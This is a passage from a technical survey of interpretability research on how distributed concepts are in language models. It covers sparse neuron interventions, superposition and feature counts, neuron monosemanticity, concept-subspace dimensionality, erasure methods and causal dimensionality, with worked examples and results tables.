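The text of the stories best predicted how quickly a vector became stable. Vectors needed more stories when the two sides used similar words. A predictor that used only word statistics had a rank correlation of 0.58 to 0.67 with stability, compared with 0.47 to 0.53 for one that used the model's embedding layer. The vectors for truthfulness versus lying and for goal alignment versus goal misgeneralization were among the slowest 5% to stabilize in every model. Word statistics therefore predicted one kind of difficulty without any measurement of how the model distributes concepts.

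### Switching on a task with 64 units

A different approach is to ask how few units one has to change to produce a behaviour. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, did this for twelve tasks, such as naming a country's capital or translating a word from English to French. They call their units neurons, but the units are entries of the attention heads' output vectors, not MLP neurons. Their method has three steps:

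1. Run the model on prompts with ten worked examples and on prompts with none. The difference in each unit's average activation sets the initial size of the push it will receive.
2. Estimate from gradients how much each push would raise the score of the correct answer, and keep the $n$ most promising units.
3. Adjust the choice of units and the strengths together, over up to 50 rounds, because the pushes affect one another.

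In the three models tested, pushing 1 to 64 units was typically enough to make the model perform the task without any examples. Qwen3-8B has about 147,000 such units. Pushing them worked better than function vectors, an earlier method that adds one dense vector, and often worked as well as putting ten worked examples in the prompt.

The third step matters for counting units. Before it, some of the 16 units with the largest estimated benefit for English-to-French translation actually lowered the correct answer's score. A count based on a ranking of individual effects would have included them.

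The result makes a task look concentrated, because a tiny fraction of units is enough, but also distributed, because small sets spread across layers clearly beat small sets confined to one layer. The count also depends on which units are counted. The model multiplies a change in one unit of an attention head's output by a fixed vector and adds the result to the residual stream, where it generally affects most coordinates, so one unit at the head can correspond to thousands of coordinates in the stream.

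The units themselves are not special either, because one can rotate a head's output space as freely as the residual stream. A push on one unit in the original head would then become a push on up to 128 units in the rotated head. The search might still find an equally small set in the rotated model, since it would again have 147,000 candidates to choose from. If it did, the small number would be evidence about the power of the search more than about where the model stores the task. Either way, the experiment shows that pushing a small set of units is enough to switch a task on, but not whether the model uses the same units when it performs the task unprompted.

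### Neurons per concept and concepts per neuron

The question "how distributed is this concept?" concerns the number of neurons per concept. The dispute about polysemantic neurons concerns the number of concepts per neuron. People often treat the two as one problem, probably because a simple identity connects them. If a layer has $N$ neurons and $C$ concepts, and one draws a link wherever a neuron takes part in a concept, both ways of counting the links must agree:

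$$C \times (\text{neurons per concept}) = N \times (\text{concepts per neuron}).$$

Suppose the concepts in a layer with 10,000 neurons use an average of 50 neurons each. With 200 concepts, every neuron could carry exactly one. With 2,000 concepts, the average neuron would carry ten. Neurons therefore have to share concepts only when the layer has enough of them, and measuring how many neurons one concept uses doesn't show how many concepts there are.

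The identity also depends on what counts as a concept. Suppose a neuron contributes to "France" and the model uses that neuron for 300 facts about France. The neuron contributes to 300 concepts if each fact counts separately, but only one if they all count as part of "France".

### Counting the features in a layer

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) estimate the number of concepts by applying the formula for effective rank to the features of an SAE. They add up how strongly each feature activates over many inputs, convert the totals into shares, and take the exponential of the entropy of those shares. This gives the number of effective features, $F$. They then divide $F$ by the number of neurons to get $\psi$, and interpret values above 1 as superposition. If the three concepts that share a plane at angles of 120 degrees are equally active,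 $F$ is 3 and $\psi$ is 1.5. The participation ratio of the covariance was 2 for the same arrangement, so this measure detects superposition that the spectrum can't.

In toy models where the researchers knew the true features, the measure correlated at 0.94 with the actual degree of superposition. Small networks trained on algorithmic tasks had a $\psi$ of at most about 1, probably because their inputs are not sparse. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, $\psi$ peaked in the early MLP layers and then declined.

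However, $F$ can be lower than the number of neurons needed to avoid interference. If the three concepts have shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, then $F$ is 2.83, but storing them at right angles still takes three dimensions. The gap can be much larger when many features are rare, and the rare features could easily be the ones that matter for safety. With 100 common features that share 90% of the activation and 10,000 rare ones that share the rest, $F$ is only about 219. A layer with 500 neurons would have a $\psi$ of 0.44 and appear to have room to spare, although 10,100 features can't fit into 500 dimensions without overlapping.

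The measure also relies on the SAE's features being correct, so any features the SAE misses or splits will distort it. And it doesn't detect mixing by rotation, which Bereska and colleagues list as a separate cause of polysemantic neurons. For example, $\psi$ is at most 1 for the tilted cat-and-dog code.

A layer with $d$ dimensions can hold at most $d$ features if they may not interfere at all, but the limit rises steeply if a small overlap is acceptable. Two random unit vectors overlap by more than $\varepsilon$ with a probability of at most $2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$, so we can draw about $e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$ of them before expecting the first pair that overlaps too much. In 4,096 dimensions, this gives about 28,000 directions for an overlap of 0.1 and about $6 \times 10^{17}$ for an overlap of 0.2. These are lower bounds, and arrangements chosen more carefully can fit more.

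The number of features active at once is a tighter constraint than the total number of features. If $k$ features are active at strength 1 along random directions in $d$ dimensions, the false reading on an inactive feature is typically about $\sqrt{k/d}$. In 4,096 dimensions, that is about 0.1 for 40 active features and 0.5 for 1,000.

Linsefors thinks this noise is one reason the neurons are unlikely to use superposition the way the residual stream does. If every part of the model stored its features in overlapping directions, the interference would be too great, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the overlap saved. She also cites VPD, a method that splits a model's weights into separate parts, which found fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If that holds generally, the spare directions in the capacity formula are mostly irrelevant to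 neurons.

### Do most neurons have one job?

In 2023 the usual view was that single neurons don't correspond to single concepts. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". Cammarata recalls that the median neuron in that study of a one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 on an interpretability rubric. He also recalls that an OpenAI project the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The same seemed true of image models. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, principal components gave more complete and understandable explanations than neurons, because neurons are a poor basis for distributed representations.

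Cammarata now estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. (A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so each neuron has two.) About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In this account, most apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons that start by detecting one thing and expand to related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron could easily think it combined unrelated things arbitrarily.

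The best evidence against arbitrary packing comes from an image model, InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable. Cammarata retrained the model with standard architectural improvements, keeping the size and the data the same, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. If the original neurons had been hard to interpret because there were too few of them for the layer's concepts, the new ones should have been hard to interpret too. This is a problem for any forecast that compares the number of concepts with the number of neurons, because neither had obviously changed.

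Cammarata admits that the 90% figure is rough. It depends on how weak an activation has to be before the rater ignores it, and on what counts as one thing. One neuron's strongest activations are about the *Titanic*, while its weaker ones also involve other voyages and steam engines. Counting only strong activations, in smaller samples, Cammarata estimates that about 97% of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures.

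Tigges and colleagues supply firmer numbers for a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it divides each layer's neurons into groups called experts and a router chooses a few groups for each token. The researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does and tested the descriptions in three ways:

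- A judge model used them to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy. The comparison was with random text, which is easier than passages on a neighbouring topic.
- Activations simulated from the description undid 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. This applies to its strong activations.
- Agents used them to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

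The last result is the most impressive of the three, because a description that only summarized known examples probably wouldn't produce it. Tigges and colleagues still accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

The 92.2% figure doesn't measure neurons per concept or concepts per neuron, because the neurons that remain serve everything the model is doing at that token. It also leaves out one expert, which is active on every token and which the researchers left untouched. inneratom-ai found that with this expert included, the researchers' rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%, although a single ranking of all the active neurons needs only 12% for the same loss. In larger models, the share of neurons needed per token falls but the number rises.

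inneratom-ai raises a second doubt, about where the cleanness comes from. Expert neurons respond to few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens that the router sends to them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, an ordinary clustering algorithm sorted the tokens instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. So in those models, much of the order comes from the sorting. This may not carry over to the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, whose router depends much less on which token it receives.

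Earlier the same year, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had reached a compatible result, finding that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, without claiming that every neuron is clean. If so, an SAE's main advantage over neurons would have to be that its features are easier to understand, which the other side disputes.

### Reading what a neuron adds

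Shone and Dunlap judge a neuron by what it adds to the residual stream, whereas most earlier work judged it by the texts that activate it. They use the J-lens, a technique from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) that finds the concepts a model is ready to put into words.

One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a prompt about a password-cracking tool and for a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron contributes the name "John" (the tool is John the Ripper). An automated description of the neuron, based on when it activates, doesn't mention John.

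By this measure, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This doesn't rule out neurons that help with one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another. The J-lens also covers only what a model could verbalize, which Gurnee and colleagues describe as a privileged set of representations on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing. A neuron could therefore have a second role that the lens doesn't detect.

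Shone and Dunlap's result on facts bears most directly on whether distributedness predicts what interpretability can find. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so facts are distributed when measured by neurons per concept. The explanation was still readable, because the neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact and the researchers could follow the several paths the model used to recall it. Facts had been a standard example of something interpretability would struggle with because it was distributed.

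Individual neurons can be useful in practice even when they aren't the best tool available. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons chosen by an AI agent or a simple search detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

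The objection from testingthewaters, that findings about neurons may not hold on unfamiliar text, applies to all of these results. Interpretability was originally meant to anticipate behaviour in situations nobody has examined, so success on familiar text is the least informative kind. The post proposes testing whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. For the Gospel prompt it probably doesn't, since anyone can guess that "John" comes next. An explanation would matter much more for a strange token that makes the model behave unexpectedly, or a system prompt that training has given unusual weight.

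This objection limits what we can predict from the finding that many neurons are readable on ordinary text, though it doesn't undermine the finding itself. A neuron with one function across a billion tokens of web pages may have a second on an adversarial prompt, and no measurement on web pages would show it.

### Distributed is not the same as illegible

A neuron count doesn't distinguish mechanisms that are easy to explain from ones that are hard to explain. Suppose a model needs 60 neurons to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". It might use 20 that respond to Paris landmarks, 20 to France and 20 to capital cities, with each group making "Paris" more likely. A researcher could explain that in a sentence. But the 60 neurons might instead respond to unrelated things such as goats, tax law and semicolons, and their outputs might just happen to add up to "Paris". The researcher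 would then have to list all 60 contributions, and would learn little from the list.

A concept can be hard to understand even when a single neuron carries it. If people have no word for the concept, a researcher will find the neuron quickly but may not understand what it represents.

Even in the readable version, the fact is hard to localize. Removing only the landmark neurons may change nothing, because the other groups can still produce the answer. Removing all 60 erases the fact, but it also damages the model's knowledge of France and of other capitals. However well one understands the neurons, no small group of them is sufficient for the fact, necessary for it and specific to it. How widely a fact is spread may therefore predict how hard it is to delete or edit, but very little about how hard it is to read.

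Even a researcher who labels every neuron correctly could misread the weights between them. The connection between two units depends on how the vector that one writes overlaps with the vector that the other reads. All these vectors share the narrow residual stream, so some overlap by accident. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies the resulting connections, which are useless or even harmful to the model's behaviour. Two units that are never active together can still have a large weight between them, which suggests a function that neither performs. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier found many such connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that went unused even across millions of tokens.

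## How many dimensions one concept takes, and how many the model uses

Many neurons can write along the same line, so counting neurons doesn't show how many dimensions a concept takes up. To find that number, researchers look for a concept subspace, a flat part of the activation space that holds the information about one concept.

Researchers count the dimensions that hold a concept in several ways, and the counts can differ widely for the same concept. Some count the dimensions a classifier needs to read the concept. Others count the dimensions they have to delete before no classifier can read it. Still others copy part of the activations from one run of the model into another and count the dimensions that restore or change a behaviour.

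### More than one subspace can hold the same concept

*A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) proposes two measurements for any candidate subspace. Retention is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the part of each activation inside the subspace. Leakage is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the part outside it. A subspace fully contains a concept if retention is as high as the accuracy of a classifier that uses the whole activation, and leakage is no higher than the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

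One experiment compared two subspaces of the activations in BERT, an older language model, using short biographies labeled by gender and profession. One subspace came from the weights of an ordinary classifier, and the other from LEACE, a method for deleting concepts. Each subspace held as much information about gender and profession as the full activations did. But a lot of that information also remained outside the classifier's subspace, while almost none remained outside LEACE's. So there is no single "gender subspace" whose dimensions one could count, because the subspace depends on the method used to find it.

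Some concepts may not fit into any small subspace. In HuBERT, a speech model, Naowarat and colleagues found small subspaces for speech sounds, but none of their five methods found a subspace that captured the identity of new speakers.

### Is an answer correct? One concept, several counts

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran most of these tests on one concept, whether an answer is correct. They gave 11 models the 817 TruthfulQA questions, which invite common misconceptions, and followed each question with a correct or an incorrect answer. They recorded the residual stream at the last token. Their score, AUC, is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They ran every test below on five of the models.

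| Model | Best number of dimensions for reading | Best number for swapping | AUC before erasure | AUC after removing one optimized direction | AUC after 32 rounds of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3 | 5 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2 Large | 3 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 3 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | 3 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2-7B | 5 | 3 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.75 |

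To read correctness from each model, Cho and colleagues trained a probe on only the directions that vary most closely with the correct/incorrect label. All 11 models did best with two to eight directions and worse with more. GPT-2's score fell from 0.76 with three directions to 0.62 with 32. They argue that if correctness were spread over many directions, adding more would either help or make no difference.

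The number of directions that gives a probe its best score can be smaller than the number that carry signal about the concept. With a fixed number of labelled answers, each extra direction adds noise as well as any signal it carries, so a direction with a weak but real signal can still lower the score. The best number is the point where noise starts to outweigh signal, and it would probably rise with more labels. It is also poorly defined. GPT-2 already reaches 0.72 with one direction. For Qwen2-7B, a second procedure moved the best number on TruthfulQA from 5 to 12, although the scores for 8 and 12 were within noise of each other.

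### Why two erasure methods disagree

The last two columns of results seem to contradict each other. In Qwen2-7B, removing one direction makes correctness unreadable, but after removing 32, correctness can still be read with an AUC of 0.75.

This is because the two methods remove different directions. RLACE searches for the direction whose removal leaves a linear classifier as close to guessing as possible. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a classifier, deletes the direction the classifier uses, trains another on what remains, and repeats.

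An invented two-coordinate example shows why the second method is slower. Suppose incorrect answers are centred on (0, 0) and correct ones on (1, 1), with independent normal noise of variance 1 in the first coordinate and 4 in the second. The best classifier gives more weight to the less noisy coordinate, so it projects the data onto (1, 0.25), with an AUC of 0.79. Deleting that direction leaves the line perpendicular to it, where the two averages still differ by 0.73 and a new classifier has an AUC of 0.60. Deleting (1, 1) instead, the direction from one average to the other, leaves a line on which the averages coincide, and the AUC drops to 0.5.

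Likewise, in any number of dimensions, a linear classifier trained in the usual way can do no better than a constant guess once two groups have the same average. RLACE can find a direction whose deletion makes the averages equal. INLP deletes a direction only partly aligned with that one, so some of the difference remains after each deletion. Overfitting slows INLP further. Its first classifier for GPT-2 had an AUC of 1.00 on its training data, far above what probes achieve on new questions, so part of what INLP deleted was noise.

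One direction is therefore enough to hide any two-valued concept from linear classifiers, no matter how many dimensions carry it. For a concept with $K$ values, $K-1$ directions are enough. The erasure count is 1 because the labels have two values (correct and incorrect), so it doesn't measure how many dimensions the model uses. Cho and colleagues accept that erasure can't distinguish a one-dimensional mechanism from an eight-dimensional one. The number of rounds, 32, depends on how well each classifier is aimed, so it isn't a count of dimensions either, but it does show that a single classifier's direction doesn't capture all of the signal.

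### What the swapping test measured

Cho and colleagues use distributed alignment search to limit the number of dimensions. This method learns a subspace of a chosen size in which swapping the activations' components between a correct and an incorrect answer flips a prediction. The best size was between one and five dimensions, and they conclude that the causal effect takes up at most five.

However, the scores are almost flat. In all five models, a one-dimensional subspace comes within 0.011 of the best AUC. The word "causal" is a bigger problem. The researchers ran the search on stored activations, without running the language model, and the swap had to flip a classifier's prediction. They therefore bounded something closer to the number of dimensions needed to read the concept than to the number the model uses. Only their steering experiment changed a model's own answers, and it used a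 single direction.

All of these counts also come from one dataset. A probe trained on TruthfulQA had an average AUC of only 0.39 to 0.66 on three other question sets. On HaluEval, whose answers refer to a passage of text, it did worse than guessing, though a probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. The two probes' directions were almost perpendicular. If each kind of question needs a few dimensions of its own, correctness in general could take many more than eight. Some of what a probe learns does carry over to other datasets, at least in the instruction-tuned models, where training on several datasets raised the AUC on a new one to between 0.73 and 0.91.

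They found that lower intrinsic dimension went with better detection of correctness, but accounted for only 18% of the variation.

### Days of the week take a plane

Correctness has two values, so a single direction could in principle represent it. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that need more than one. Two unrelated one-dimensional concepts together span two dimensions, so spanning two dimensions doesn't show that a single concept needs both. The researchers call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that never occur together, as breeds of dog might. A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates always occur together and depend on each other. On a unit circle, for example, a point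 with a horizontal coordinate of 1 must have a vertical coordinate of 0.

Real features satisfy such conditions only approximately, so the researchers scored how nearly each candidate could be split. They grouped GPT-2's SAE features into 1,000 clusters with similar directions and ranked the clusters by a combined score. The clusters for days of the week, months of the year and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. Each formed a circle in calendar order. The clearest circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components, and the first tracked how strongly the concept was active. When that strength is included, the days lie on something like a cone in three dimensions.

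To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They replaced the activation at the day's token with its average over all prompts, plus the point on the circle for a different day. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this shifted the answer almost as much as copying the entire activation from a prompt with that other day. A plane was therefore nearly enough for the model to identify the day. The experiment didn't test whether the plane is also necessary, since the researchers averaged out the other dimensions in case backup copies of the day might exist there.

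They also placed the activation at points inside and outside the circle. Mistral's answer depended mostly on the angle, as expected if the model uses the two dimensions together.

| Model | Correct on days (49 prompts) | Correct on months (144 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 also has the circles but does no better than guessing. So the same two-dimensional representation can support a computation in one model but not in another, and no measurement of the circle's shape would reveal the difference.

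It is unclear how common such concepts are. Engels and colleagues found few others they could interpret, and they don't know whether more exist in higher dimensions, where their method might miss them.

### How many dimensions restore a behaviour

In a restoration experiment, researchers disrupt a model's behaviour and then restore its activations a few dimensions at a time. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, used this method to study how a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. They gave Llama-3-8B 12 examples of a relation, such as countries and their capitals, followed by a new question. It answered 66.0% of the questions correctly with good examples and 40.0% with scrambled ones. They then copied layer 30 activations at the final token from the run with good examples into the run with scrambled ones.

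| What they copied | Dimensions | Accuracy | Share of the gap restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 4,096 | 65.5% | 98.1% |
| The concept subspace | 73 | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| Everything else | 4,023 | 40.0% | 0% |

Tang and colleagues kept the smallest set of directions that held 98% of the covariance between the activations and the targets. The size of this subspace was stable across runs, at 68 to 73 dimensions, but a stricter or looser cutoff would have changed it. The subspace covers 34 relations together, so its size is not the size of one concept.

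The controls are good. Using the subspace to switch the model from one relation to another worked in 58.8% of cases, compared with about 3% for a random subspace of the same size or one from an unrelated task. My main doubt is about the layer. Layer 30 is almost at the end of a 32-layer model, which has probably worked out much of the answer by then, so copying 73 dimensions there may carry over answers as well as the task.

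The number of dimensions can vary widely within a single network. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, built a small 12-layer transformer in which many feed-forward units compute an explicit "A and B". Deleting any one of these units changed almost nothing, but deleting all of them clearly made the model's predictions worse. The layer could hold many copies of a few operations, or it could spread each operation over many units. To tell which, Oskin deleted all the "A and B" units in a layer and added back an approximation of their joint output with a limited number of dimensions. In the first layer, 4 dimensions restored 95% of the effect. In two of the last layers, restoring the effect took about 256 of the stream's 768 dimensions.

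The first layer therefore repeats a handful of operations, with around 180 units for each, while the late layers' operations are far more varied. Whether the late layers spread a concept over many units seems to depend on the kind of concept. Even in a late layer, one unit detected line breaks perfectly, and the best single unit for digits did slightly better than the best weighted sum of all the units. But a signal for clause and sentence boundaries was spread over 21 units, and no single unit reproduced it.

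A dimension count based on variance would have missed this. In every layer, one direction held 74–90% of the variance in these units' activations, which keeps the participation ratio below 2. But restoring that direction alone in one late layer recovered only 3.7% of the effect, so the useful computation was in the many directions with little variance.

Oskin trained each model only once, at 125 million parameters and with an unusual design, so the increase with depth may not be general. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) reports something like the reverse for ordinary models. It approximates each feed-forward block with a linear map and measures the map's effective rank. The first block had a rank of 202 in GPT-2 and 376 in a Pythia model, while several later blocks had ranks between 1 and 4. The two experiments measure different things, and outliers dominate the low-rank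 blocks, but together the results rule out a simple rule that early layers need few dimensions and late layers need many. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) uses a third kind of test and reports that transformations isolating concept or token information in Llama-2-7B keep their accuracy down to rank 256, out of a possible 4,096.

### A subspace the model can do without

A subspace may be easy to read and still make no difference when researchers delete it. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, studied this in two-layer transformers that complete sequences of nested brackets, such as ([{}]). To choose the right closing bracket, a model has to know which of the brackets still open was opened last. The researchers trained probes to read two other quantities from the residual stream: depth, the number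 of brackets currently open, and distance, how far apart two brackets are in the nesting. They then deleted the directions the probes used.

| What they removed | Drop in accuracy on distant bracket pairs |
|---|---|
| 2 dimensions for distance | 0.0 points |
| 2 random dimensions | 19.7 points |
| 8 dimensions for distance | 1.5 points |
| 8 random dimensions | 48.5 points |
| The attention link to the matching bracket | 96.7 points |
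| A random attention link | 1.4 points |

The last two rows come from harder versions of the task. In those versions, too, deleting depth had no effect on accuracy, even though the probes accounted for 71–89% of the variation in depth.

The distance result is weaker than it looks, because the model's distance probe was poor. Its predictions correlated at only 0.35 with the true distance, and its errors were larger than if it had always guessed the average. Random directions also did much more damage, which is odd. Perhaps the probe's directions avoid the ones the output depends on.

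Another of their experiments complicates the conclusion further. Sharma and colleagues removed the probe's directions from the queries and keys, the two vectors, computed from the residual stream, that attention compares to weight tokens. Attention to the matching bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89 from a starting level close to 1. Timing probably explains the contrast with the earlier result. The probes read the stream after the last layer, when attention had already located the matching bracket and the model had no further use for depth or distance. A causal count therefore applies only to the place where the researcher intervened, because information that is important at one point in a network can be dispensable a step later.

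### Counting the dimensions that a whole layer uses

One can also ask how many dimensions of a layer affect the output at all, without choosing a concept first. This would avoid the circularity of having to find a concept before measuring it. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, define such a count in three steps:

1. For each text $x$, take the Jacobian $J(x)$. This matrix gives the change in every output score for a small change in each coordinate of the residual stream.
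2. Multiply it by its own transpose and average over texts: $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}_x\left[J(x)^{T}J(x)\right]$.
3. Compute the effective rank of $\Sigma$. This is the causal dimensionality, $\kappa$.

Suppose a layer has two coordinates and the model has one output score. On half of the texts the score changes by 2 for each unit of the first coordinate and ignores the second. On the other half it changes by 1 for each unit of the second and ignores the first. The average is then

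$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}4 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\\ 0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The shares are 0.8 and 0.2, so $\kappa$ is about 1.65, but the model uses exactly one dimension on any one text. Averaging over varied texts adds up the dimensions of many different behaviours, so $\kappa$ can be large even if each behaviour uses very few.

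Calculating $\kappa$ exactly takes thousands of backward passes per text, so Sarkar and Deka estimated it indirectly, by counting SAE features. (A more direct estimate looks feasible, because a backward pass from a random mixture of the output scores gives one sample vector, and the covariance of many such vectors converges to $\Sigma$.) They multiplied each feature's activation by the gradient, which approximates how much the output would change without that feature, and counted the feature as causally active if the result exceeded a fixed threshold. They repeated the count for seven SAEs of increasing width, all trained on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions.

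| SAE width | Causally active features |
|---|---|
| 16,384 | 328 |
| 32,768 | 240 |
| 65,536 | 171 |
| 131,072 | 532 |
| 262,144 | 488 |
| 524,288 | 763 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,427 |

From the narrowest SAE to the widest, the number of features that fire grew 15.6-fold, from 15,973 to 249,566, while the number of causally active ones grew only 4.35-fold. Sarkar and Deka think the second number is approaching a limit set by the model. They fitted a curve that levels off,

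$$N(m) = \kappa\left(1 - e^{-m/\tau}\right),$$

to the four largest widths $m$, with $\tau$ controlling how fast it does so. The fit gives a $\kappa$ of about 1,990, or 86% of the layer's dimensions.

The data barely constrain this number. Its 95% interval runs from 545 to 5,130, well past the maximum possible value of 2,304. The count in the table shows no sign of levelling off either. It grew 1.87-fold over the last doubling of width, more than over the previous doubling and more than the fitted curve's 1.55-fold.

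The slow growth also depends on the threshold. With a threshold ten times lower, the number of causally active features grew 21.4-fold, which is faster than the number of features that fire. Sarkar and Deka had decided in advance that growth should stay below tenfold for at least four of five thresholds. It stayed below tenfold for three, so they report the test as failed. They attribute the failure to noise at low thresholds, which is plausible, but noise can't be distinguished from a very weak effect here.

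Several features can share nearly the same direction, so even a precise count of features wouldn't give the number of dimensions. In another family of SAEs, where more features fire at once as the width increases, the causally active count reached 28,801, over 12 times the number of dimensions. Sarkar and Deka discard that series for this reason and prefer the one where the number firing stays constant. But features can overlap there too, so 1,427 features need not span 1,427 dimensions. The count also depends on the SAE. When the researchers replaced the part that computes feature activations with a random matrix, the count rose from 328 to 3,040, although the language model was unchanged. In a toy model with 50 known causal directions, the trained SAEs recovered none of them in 24 runs.

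The participation ratio of the feature scores, which needs no threshold, stayed at about 280 at all widths, or 12% of the layer's dimensions. It is again a soft count of features, and Sarkar and Deka don't claim that it is a strict lower bound on $\kappa$. Still, depending on the measure, a reader could conclude from the same experiment that the layer uses an eighth of its dimensions or nearly all of them.

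For comparison, *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) measured effective rank from activations alone in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and found it was around 90% of the width for the residual stream and 60% for the attention output. If the 86% figure is right and the two models are similar, counting the dimensions that affect the output gives almost the same result as counting the dimensions that vary.

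### Does a larger model use more dimensions?

Sarkar and Deka also claim that $\kappa$ doesn't grow with model size, because a larger model performs the same computations on the same text more accurately. Their main evidence is that Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B both have 328 causally active features at an SAE width of 16,384.

The counts are equal because they set each model's threshold at the 98th percentile of its own scores, so 2% of the 16,384 features, or 328, pass. A model with random weights would give the same count, as long as its scores weren't tied. For the same reason, the count is 328 at all eight depths they examined. They acknowledge this and base the claim on the shape of the score distributions.

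The evidence for a similar shape is reasonable. Applying the larger model's threshold to the smaller model's scores selected 336 features instead of 328. Varying the threshold from a tenth to ten times its value kept the ratio between the two models' counts between 0.95 and 1.00. About 98% of features are inactive in both models, but this adds little evidence because the percentile largely guarantees it.

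But two models can have similar score distributions and different causal dimensions. Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 dimensions per layer. If it used 86% of them, like the smaller model, its $\kappa$ would be about 3,080. If it instead had the same $\kappa$ as the smaller model, 1,990, it would use 56%. Results from a single SAE width can't distinguish these cases, and Sarkar and Deka agree that the larger model needs a full sweep.

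Another result in the same paper may matter more for predicting how hard a particular behaviour will be to trace. Earlier researchers had identified 56 SAE features involved in how Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with their subjects. When Sarkar and Deka scored features on prompts from that task, the top 5% included 55 of the 56. Scoring on general text recovered only 4% of them. Measuring what a layer uses in general therefore gave almost no information about what this behaviour uses. The task prompts solved the problem, but they were available only because someone had already chosen the behaviour to study.

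## How the measures change as models grow

Whether larger models are more distributed depends on the measure and on whether it counts units or gives their share of the total. Suppose a layer grows from 1,000 neurons to 2,000, and the number needed for some text rises from 400 to 600. Its activity is then more distributed by count but less distributed by share, which falls from 40% to 30%.

### Widening a layer mostly adds weak directions

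The cleanest way to study size is to change one thing at a time. Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, trained small Llama-style models from scratch with eight different feed-forward widths, from one to eight times the width of the residual stream. They computed the covariance spectrum of the neurons' activations in each layer, and from it the effective rank (which they call soft rank) and the participation ratio (hard rank). These are some of their results for a model with 130 million parameters, as medians across layers:

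| Neurons per layer | Effective rank | Share of width | Participation ratio | Share of width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 135 | 18% | 14 | 1.8% |
| 1,536 | 442 | 29% | 30 | 2.0% |
| 3,072 | 582 | 19% | 25 | 0.8% |
| 6,144 | 1,257 | 20% | 53 | 0.9% |

Making the layer eight times wider multiplied the effective rank by 9.3 but the participation ratio by only 3.8. Jha and Reagen fit each measure with a power law, $D^{\beta}$, where $D$ is the number of neurons. Doubling the width doubles the measure if $\beta$ is 1 and multiplies it by 1.41 if $\beta$ is 0.5. In models of three sizes, $\beta$ was between 0.87 and 1.07 for effective rank and between 0.41 and 0.60 for participation ratio.

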